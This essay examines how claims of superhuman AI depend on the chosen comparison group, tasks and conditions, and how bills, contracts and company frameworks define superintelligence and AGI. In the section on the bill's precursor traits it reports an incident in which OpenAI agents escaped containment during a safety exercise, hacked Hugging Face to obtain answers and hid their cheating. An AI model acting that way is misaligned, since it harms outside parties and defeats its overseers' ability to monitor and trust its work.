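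They also considered a "human obsolescence" definition, which doesn't need a date. It counts a system as a superintelligence if it does virtually as well alone as it does with a large group of people helping it. They rejected this definition partly because it might set the bar much higher, since people might still be able to improve an AI's work long after the AI had overtaken them. They also thought it would encourage the mistake of thinking that people were no longer needed. Even if people had no thinking left to contribute, somebody would still have to direct the machine towards results that people want.

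Fixing the date keeps the human standard from changing as people get better tools, but it makes the comparison less useful for some purposes. A bank that wants to know whether an AI could defeat its security staff needs to compare it with staff who have today's tools, including AI, because an AI that could beat any number of experts from 2010 could still lose to today's staff.

Nobody can assemble the imaginary experts either, so we have to guess what they would have achieved. History is only a rough guide. Mathematicians had long failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but tens of thousands of them never worked on it together under a common plan. So we don't know whether even Alpöge and Claude's proof exceeds the bar for that one problem. Genewein and colleagues call their descriptions informal, and to discuss how AGI might lead to superintelligence, they need only a clear gap between the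 two. Their bar is better suited to that discussion than to certifying a particular machine.

### Which tasks

The choice of problems can also decide a result. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* pointed out that the score needed for a gold medal depends only on how well the human contestants do, while people and AI find problems hard for different reasons. Neither Google's system nor OpenAI's solved the sixth problem in 2025. If the organisers had replaced one of the other five with a problem that was as hard for the AI systems as the sixth, but no harder for the students than the original, both systems would have missed gold without being any less able.

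Some tests deliberately use tasks that are hard for AI. For *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) collected research problems that mathematicians had solved but not published. They first tried the candidates on several leading models and dropped two because a model had found a close result in the literature for each. The models solved none of the remaining ten. This screening made the final set somewhat harder for AI than the original candidates, so a score on it doesn't measure the share of all research problems that AI can solve. The test also covers only proofs. Abouzaid and colleagues consider finding interesting conjectures at least as important, but they had no concrete proposal for testing it.

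A problem can also sound harder than it is. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran a Google DeepMind system on 700 of Erdős's problems that a public database listed as open. Most of those it solved were quite elementary, although they had been open for decades. One was nearly identical to a question on a 2012 exam used to select China's olympiad team. "Open" meant only that the database had no solution, which may be because few people had tried to find one.

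### What counts as the system

Abouzaid and colleagues gave their ten problems to four AI systems. Together the systems solved seven, but any one of them may have solved fewer. One system was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and the other three were "harnesses", programs that academic teams had built around publicly available models. The organisers found that a harness can produce better mathematics than the model inside it, though at a substantial cost. A harness's result therefore measures the whole system rather than the model alone.

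They also controlled how much people could help. In an earlier round, anyone could enter and nobody checked whether the AI had worked alone. In the second round, the organisers ran every system themselves, without human guidance, and gave each one 24 hours for all ten problems. By contrast, the IMO's president said of the 2025 AI results that the IMO could not validate the methods, the amount of computing or whether people had been involved, according to Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*.

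People disagree about whether many copies of a model should count as one contestant. Mowshowitz thinks they should, since a person also uses many neurons at once. Genewein and colleagues allow a single superintelligence to consist of millions of copies. They compare it with a large group of people, so they don't have to distinguish individuals from groups. This seems fair, because the copies can also work as a group.

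Feng and colleagues propose classifying results that people and AI produce together by three degrees of autonomy (mostly human, collaborative and essentially autonomous) and five levels of novelty, from negligible to a landmark breakthrough. They put none of their own results in the top two levels of novelty. The Riemann proof would presumably count as a landmark breakthrough, and as collaborative, since Alpöge guided Claude. The dispute over Anthropic's CRISPR-like enzyme system is partly about how autonomous the discovery was.

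The person filling in the grid still has to make some decisions. In one of Feng and colleagues' examples, the AI did all the mathematics without human intervention, but people chose the problem and wrote the final paper. Whether that counts as autonomous research depends on whether research includes choosing problems.

### One success or every time

AI systems often produce many solutions and submit the one they rate highest. Scientific American compares this to several students working separately and handing in only their best answer, which would probably raise human scores too. A score obtained this way shows what the system can do at its best, which may be much better than what it does reliably.

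*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures how reliably models answer 544 questions that are meant to be easy for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. The reliability score for a group is the chance that, if four of the six answers to each question are picked at random, all 16 are correct.

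If a model answers three questions in a group correctly all six times, and the fourth correctly five times out of six, its accuracy on a single try is 95.8%. Its reliability score for the group is 33%, because only five of the 15 ways to pick four of the six answers to the fourth question leave out the wrong one.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but their reliability scores averaged 85.8%. Small differences in accuracy became large differences in reliability:

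| Model | Correct on a single try | All 16 answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

Kelly and colleagues didn't measure human reliability, so their results don't show that people are more reliable than these models. Four people answered the first question in each group once, and they were right 90.8% of the time. That figure is somewhat inflated, because the researchers had already removed questions that fewer than three of the four got right. If a person had a 90.8% chance of getting each question right and made mistakes independently, they would get all four questions in a group right only 68% of the time, even without having to repeat any answers. This is a rough estimate, since people may make the same kind of mistake on similar questions, and a careful person might do better. But it suggests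 that Astra may be more reliable than an ordinary person on these questions, even though Kelly and colleagues chose them partly because earlier models had got them wrong.

Which score matters depends on how the system will be used. One correct proof in a thousand attempts may be enough if a computer can check them all, but a system that reads the labels on medicine bottles has to be right every time.

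### One result against three groups

One of the ten First Proof problems concerned stochastic partial differential equations, which describe systems that change partly at random. One AI system solved it with a new approach that differed from the human solution and impressed the referees. Whether this result is superhuman depends on which people the system is compared with.

It is clearly superhuman compared with a median adult, who would struggle even to understand the question.

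The AI is probably superhuman compared with a leading expert who has a day to solve the problem, but nobody has checked. The organisers asked for problems that needed a nonstandard insight, so an expert might well fail to solve one in a day. An experimenter could check by giving a day to several specialists who hadn't seen the problem or its solution. The specialists would have a slight advantage, because the AI had to solve nine other problems in the same 24 hours.

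The AI isn't superhuman compared with a research field given ten years, because the field includes the three mathematicians who had already solved the problem, with a proof of at most eight pages. No First Proof problem could show that an AI can solve something a whole field can't, because the organisers accepted only problems that people had solved.

These verdicts don't contradict each other, because each compares the same proof with a different group.

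### Are these choices a definition of intelligence?

One could object that capability tests still depend on a definition of intelligence, because choosing the tasks, the conditions and the people AI is compared with amounts to choosing a definition. Aguilera Briones points out that the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves at least these three choices unstated, and that they largely determine the answer. Someone who tests AI on olympiad problems will get a different answer from someone who has it count coffee mugs, and each may have chosen the test that fits their idea of intelligence.

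People can accept a test result without accepting it as a measure of intelligence. Feser thinks computers only imitate intelligence, and Chen and colleagues think AI already has general intelligence, but both can agree that Astra answered 97.8% of Kelly and colleagues' questions correctly. A claim that a system exceeds a stated group at stated tasks under stated conditions doesn't use the word "intelligence", so it passes the elimination test. People may still argue about whether the tasks are worth testing, but that is a separate question from whether the machine can do them.

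This reply doesn't work for every claim about capability. Genewein and colleagues propose their bar as a definition of "superintelligence", and someone who cares about different tasks can reject it. The reply also fails when a headline says only that AI has beaten humans, without giving the conditions.

The objection is strongest when someone uses a test result to predict how a machine will do at untested tasks, which is usually what people want to know. For example, a factory owner might want to use an AI's score at counting mugs to predict whether it could inspect parts on a production line. That prediction requires a theory of what the mug test measures.

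We have a rough theory of this kind for people, based on long experience of which abilities go together. Kelly and colleagues found that it can fail badly for AI. People did worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. Counting objects and reading text in pictures were among the easiest tasks for people but among the hardest for the models. Across 19 types of question, those that were easier for people tended to be harder for models, with a correlation of −0.64 between human and model accuracy. Even within a group of very similar questions, a model that failed one was only slightly more likely to fail the others.

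The common factor in benchmark scores is little help here, because it compares models only with each other. In First Proof, the systems tended to do best when a problem resembled published results. Three systems solved a problem in discrete geometry by adapting the problem author's earlier proof of a similar result, while none made substantial progress on a problem in metric geometry. This suggests that a system's overall score would be a poor guide to its performance on a problem unlike anything in print.

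V*, one of the picture tests in *HumanVQA*, shows how accurate scores could mislead someone who has the wrong explanation for them. It asks about fine details in high-resolution images. People choosing between two answers were right only 60.6% of the time, even when they saw the question first and had no time limit, though a published human score for the full test is 98.95%. On one question, 13 of 14 vision-language models were right, but at most two of the roughly five people in each condition were. Kang and colleagues suggest that some details may have been too small to see on a fixed-size screen. If so, the models did better on those questions because they received a clearer image, and their advantage might disappear if people could zoom in. But if the models are better at searching a crowded scene, they should keep their advantage. Letting people zoom in and testing both people and models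 on new pictures could distinguish the two explanations.

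## How laws and contracts decide whether superhuman AI has arrived

People debating superhuman AI can usually leave open whether it exists, but a court has to settle that question to apply a ban on it, and two companies have to settle a similar one if their contract changes when AI reaches the human level. Whoever drafts the ban or contract can define the term, name an ability to test for, or appoint somebody to decide. Most drafters combine these methods, and their choice often affects the answer more than the state of the technology does.

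### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would permanently prohibit superintelligent AI in the United States. It has not become law. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reported that the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, although several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it.

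Sanders and Casar's summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines a superintelligence as a system that meets either of two criteria. The first covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that "can easily be modified" to do so. The second covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government".

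The first criterion is a loose definition. It would cover a system that only matches people, which most writers would call AGI. "A broad range" is a weaker requirement than Bostrom's "virtually all domains", and the summary doesn't specify which humans to use for the comparison. If they are median adults, a prosecutor could argue quite convincingly that the leading models of late 2026 already qualify, since they outperform such adults at mathematics, programming and much else. A defence lawyer could answer that human cognitive performance means the whole profile of an adult mind, on which GPT-5 scored only 57%, and could call a witness from DeepMind to testify that current models are not general enough. The wording about easy modification favours the prosecutor. Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on the software around it, so a company could hardly defend a model by citing a low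 score in one set-up.

News coverage described a narrower ban than the summary did. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* quotes a statement from Sanders's office about systems that "surpass human intelligence", and Fortune described a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability". Unlike those wordings, the summary would also ban a machine that only matches human ability.

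The second criterion is the conquest test, which nobody can run safely, so officials would have to judge from tests of the abilities it requires, such as hacking. No published result shows that a current model could disempower humanity. But undermining one government is much easier, and a court might have to decide whether a system that could break into federal agencies meets the criterion.

#### The precursor traits

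Another provision of the bill probably matters more for today's models than either criterion. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) explains that the bill defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. The first is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of the six.

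Reason objects that the sponsors have already said today's AI has this trait. Their press release stated that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get round restrictions to hack into computers, which is also on the list. Reason grants that people could argue over "greatly". METR estimated that progress at Anthropic on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI's help with research, and that may or may not count as great acceleration. But Reason says the word "automate" needs no such qualifier.

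But automating a process may mean automating all of it or only some of it. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did all the engineering on two research questions, but the original researchers rejected the results. A judge who read the bill as requiring automation of the whole process could find that those agents didn't have the trait, regardless of what the press release said.

The charge is stronger against other traits. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists the capacity to deceive humans as one of them. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes an incident Sanders cited, in which over a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise, hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment, and tried to hide their cheating. Read literally, the trait would even cover GPT-4.5,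 which passed the Turing test.

#### Leaving the boundary to experts

Defenders of the bill can reply that laws often leave such boundaries to experts. American law requires a new drug to be safe and effective, and the Food and Drug Administration decides which drugs are. The bill would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, with a board of experts to advise it. Companies would submit their plans before development and get final approval before public deployment. The department could choose which humans and tasks to use in its tests, and change the tests as the models changed.

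This is a good reply for the approval process, since a company would get an answer before it released anything. It is weaker for the criminal ban, under which a person could go to prison for up to 20 years. According to Reason, the penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to tell what it forbids. The experts would also only advise, and a cabinet department would decide. The president can dismiss the department's head, so the official answer to whether superintelligence exists might change after an election.

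### Bans that don't mention human intelligence

The *UK ASI Security Bill* defines a superintelligence without comparing it to people, as an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the relevant human authorities. ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligent AI, drafted the bill, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it in September 2026. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* points out that such bills, which MPs propose without the government's backing, very rarely become law.

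Feser and Chen could agree on whether a system meets this definition, because it depends only on what the system can do to the authorities. But the bill uses "superintelligence" as a label for dangerous AI, which is far from what most people mean by the word. A hacking program that could disable every police network in the country might qualify even if it could do nothing else, while a system that outdid every scientist alive would be legal if it posed no threat to the state.

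Small differences in wording also change how much such a definition covers. An earlier proposal, ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, described systems that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". Because of the "and", a system would need all three abilities to count. Under the later bill, the ability to circumvent the authorities would be enough on its own, provided that the damage was serious.

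Drafters also have to define "AI system", and many do it badly. *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Weitzel, 2025) reviewed a hundred official definitions from 62 jurisdictions and international bodies. A quarter of the jurisdictions used definitions that would treat a sundial as AI, and another third didn't define AI at all. ControlAI's bill would exclude a sundial because it covers only a system that adapts its behaviour "in ways not fully specified in advance by its developers".

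Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) summarises an American bill, proposed by Senator Josh Hawley, that would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI systems for dangerous behaviour. The bill defines those systems by the computing used to train them, with a threshold of 10^26 operations. Anyone with the company's records can check that number, but it doesn't measure what a system can do. As developers learn to train models with less computing, a system could fall below the threshold and still be more capable than the ones that prompted the bill.

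### The clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

The best-known attempt to settle the question by contract began in 2019, when Microsoft first invested in OpenAI. Microsoft received rights to OpenAI's technology, but those rights excluded AGI, and OpenAI's board would determine when the company had attained it. The board could use the definition in OpenAI's charter, but in practice the clause relied on the board's judgment. The board ran a company that stood to gain from declaring that it had attained AGI, while Microsoft stood to lose access to what might be OpenAI's most valuable product.

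The companies later tied AGI to $100 billion in profits, according to leaked documents that Fletcher and Khan describe. This looks more objective than a board's opinion, since accountants can count profits, but Fletcher and Khan ask how one would establish that the AI itself had "generated" the money. The figure also has little to do with ability. A pleasant chatbot with a billion subscribers might reach it before a system that could prove any theorem, if few people wanted to pay for theorems. A system could become AGI without changing, because another quarter of sales could bring profits up to the threshold.

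In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Less also depended on the verdict, because Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models developed after AGI. But OpenAI would stop sharing its revenue with Microsoft once the panel confirmed AGI, so it still had a reason to want that verdict. The panel was an improvement on the board, but the companies' announcement included no definition of AGI for it to apply. Marcus and Agüera y Arcas, for example, would both be independent of the two companies but would reach opposite verdicts, so the choice of members might have determined the result.

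In April 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would run until 2030 regardless of its technological progress. This removed most of what still depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. When Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era that September, his claim did not affect what OpenAI owed Microsoft.

Fletcher and Khan argue that a threshold like this can reward postponement and vagueness even when the technical facts stay the same. The history supports them in one respect, since the parties never settled what AGI was. Over seven years they used a board, a profit figure and a panel to decide whether it had arrived, and then made the payments independent of it.

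#### Musk's lawsuit

In February 2024 Elon Musk, who helped to found OpenAI and now owns a rival AI business, asked a California court to rule that GPT-4 was AGI, which would have put it outside Microsoft's licence. He withdrew the suit in June, before the court had ruled on this, and sued again in federal court in August. Fletcher and Khan cite a claim from a filing in the second case that GPT-4 and two of its successors had already achieved a form of AGI.

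The claim would have been hard to defend under most definitions. GPT-4 scored 27% on the scale that Hendrycks and colleagues later built, and in 2024 it could not have replaced people in most paid work, which OpenAI's charter requires of AGI. But the judge would first have had to choose a definition. In May 2026 a jury found that Musk had brought his claims too late, so the trial ended without a verdict on whether any model was AGI.

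In its dispute with Microsoft, OpenAI would gain from having built AGI, but in its dispute with Musk it was better off if it hadn't.

### A new name for the same machines

On September 22, 2026, President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that the US government would start calling artificial intelligence "super intelligence", according to Tom's Guide (*Trump wants to rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’*). Roll Call quotes him as saying he wanted the change because the word "artificial" "makes it sound fake". The new name didn't change what any machine could do, but anyone who adopted it could truthfully say that superintelligence existed and that millions of people used it at work, because the term would cover all AI, including email filters.

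Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill the day after the speech. In Trump's sense of the word, a ban on superintelligence would ban all AI, but Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he was enthusiastic about the medical breakthroughs AI might bring.

Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, argues that the language of AI has been promotional from the beginning, and that it misdirects public concern and derails law and policy. John McCarthy chose "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 funding proposal, largely to set his project apart from cybernetics, the leading approach of the time. Trump's renaming of AI supports Sinha's point about public concern better than the one about law. A statute that defines "superintelligence" covers the same systems whatever the president calls them, but the new name can mislead people in speeches and headlines, which have no definitions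 clause. Trump also said in his speech that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States was well ahead of China. If he meant AI in general, the country leads in something that exists, but nobody yet has superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

Sinha recommends the approach of the legal scholar Daniel Solove, who gave up looking for a single essence of privacy and dealt with a cluster of distinct protections instead. Some AI companies have taken much the same approach to dangerous AI.

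### Thresholds for particular abilities

The leading AI companies publish safety frameworks that set thresholds for specific abilities. When a model reaches a threshold, the company adds safeguards or holds the model back. OpenAI's April 2025 framework set its "high" threshold for biology at giving meaningful help to people with only basic technical training who want to make a known biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic's May 2025 policy had a threshold for fully automating the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic. Later that year, Google DeepMind added a manipulation threshold for models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations.

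These thresholds can all be stated without the word "intelligence", and they specify much of what the first criterion of Sanders's bill leaves out. Anthropic's threshold names the comparison group and the job. OpenAI's also specifies the tools, since the model's help must go beyond what people could get from the tools available in 2021. Like DeepMind's imaginary experts of 2010, the 2021 baseline keeps the standard from rising as AI improves.

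OpenAI's "critical" level for AI that improves itself could be met in two ways. One still used the word "superhuman": it required a "superhuman" research agent, which leaves open how many researchers the agent has to beat. The other was an improvement as large as a new generation of models, achieved in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. The second is much easier to check, but a company that waits for it will only find out after the acceleration has begun.

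Applying a threshold also requires judging what counts as "meaningful help", and the company that wants to sell the model makes that judgement. OpenAI's decision that Astra had reached the critical level for cybersecurity deserves some trust because it led the company to withhold part of its own product. But a warning that a product is too powerful to sell may also be effective advertising. The 2025 framework also let OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

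### Who wrote it, who certifies it and who may revise it

Aguilera Briones would ask of every definition who wrote it, who profits from a particular verdict, who certifies that a system meets it, whether outsiders can verify this, and who may revise it. He thinks people have reason to suspect a definition whose author profits from it, just as they have reason to suspect a safety standard written by the firm it regulates, however good its technical content. He doesn't think the author's profit makes the definition false.

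| Wording | Who wrote it | Who decides whether a system meets it | Who may revise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders and Casar | The new department, and the courts in criminal cases | Congress |
| UK ASI Security Bill | ControlAI | The courts, in criminal cases | Parliament |
| OpenAI–Microsoft clause, as of October 2025 | The two companies | OpenAI, then a panel of experts | The two companies |
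| OpenAI's safety framework | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |

Campaigners have interests too, though usually not financial ones. ControlAI wants to stop superintelligence, so a broad definition suits it, and the word helps attract attention that a bill about "AI systems that interfere with public authorities" might not get. AI companies benefit from a high standard when meeting it would bring regulation, and from a low one when they are raising money or launching a product. They can use both most easily when the two standards have different names. OpenAI could let its users decide whether it had reached AGI while privately applying its own cybersecurity threshold.

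The safety framework has the clearest wording of the four but the least independent judge. The American bill has vague criteria, but a public authority would apply them. A legislature could write thresholds as specific as the companies' into law and have a public body test for them. In Britain, AISI could do some of this work, since it already runs its own hacking tests on the leading models.

Most countries have nothing like it. Aguilera Briones is especially concerned about those that import both the technology and the categories that come with it. He says they lack "definitional sovereignty", the institutional capacity to contest, certify and revise such a category. If a small country copied OpenAI's definition of AGI into its own law and had no way to test a model, it would depend on a foreign company to say when the law applied.
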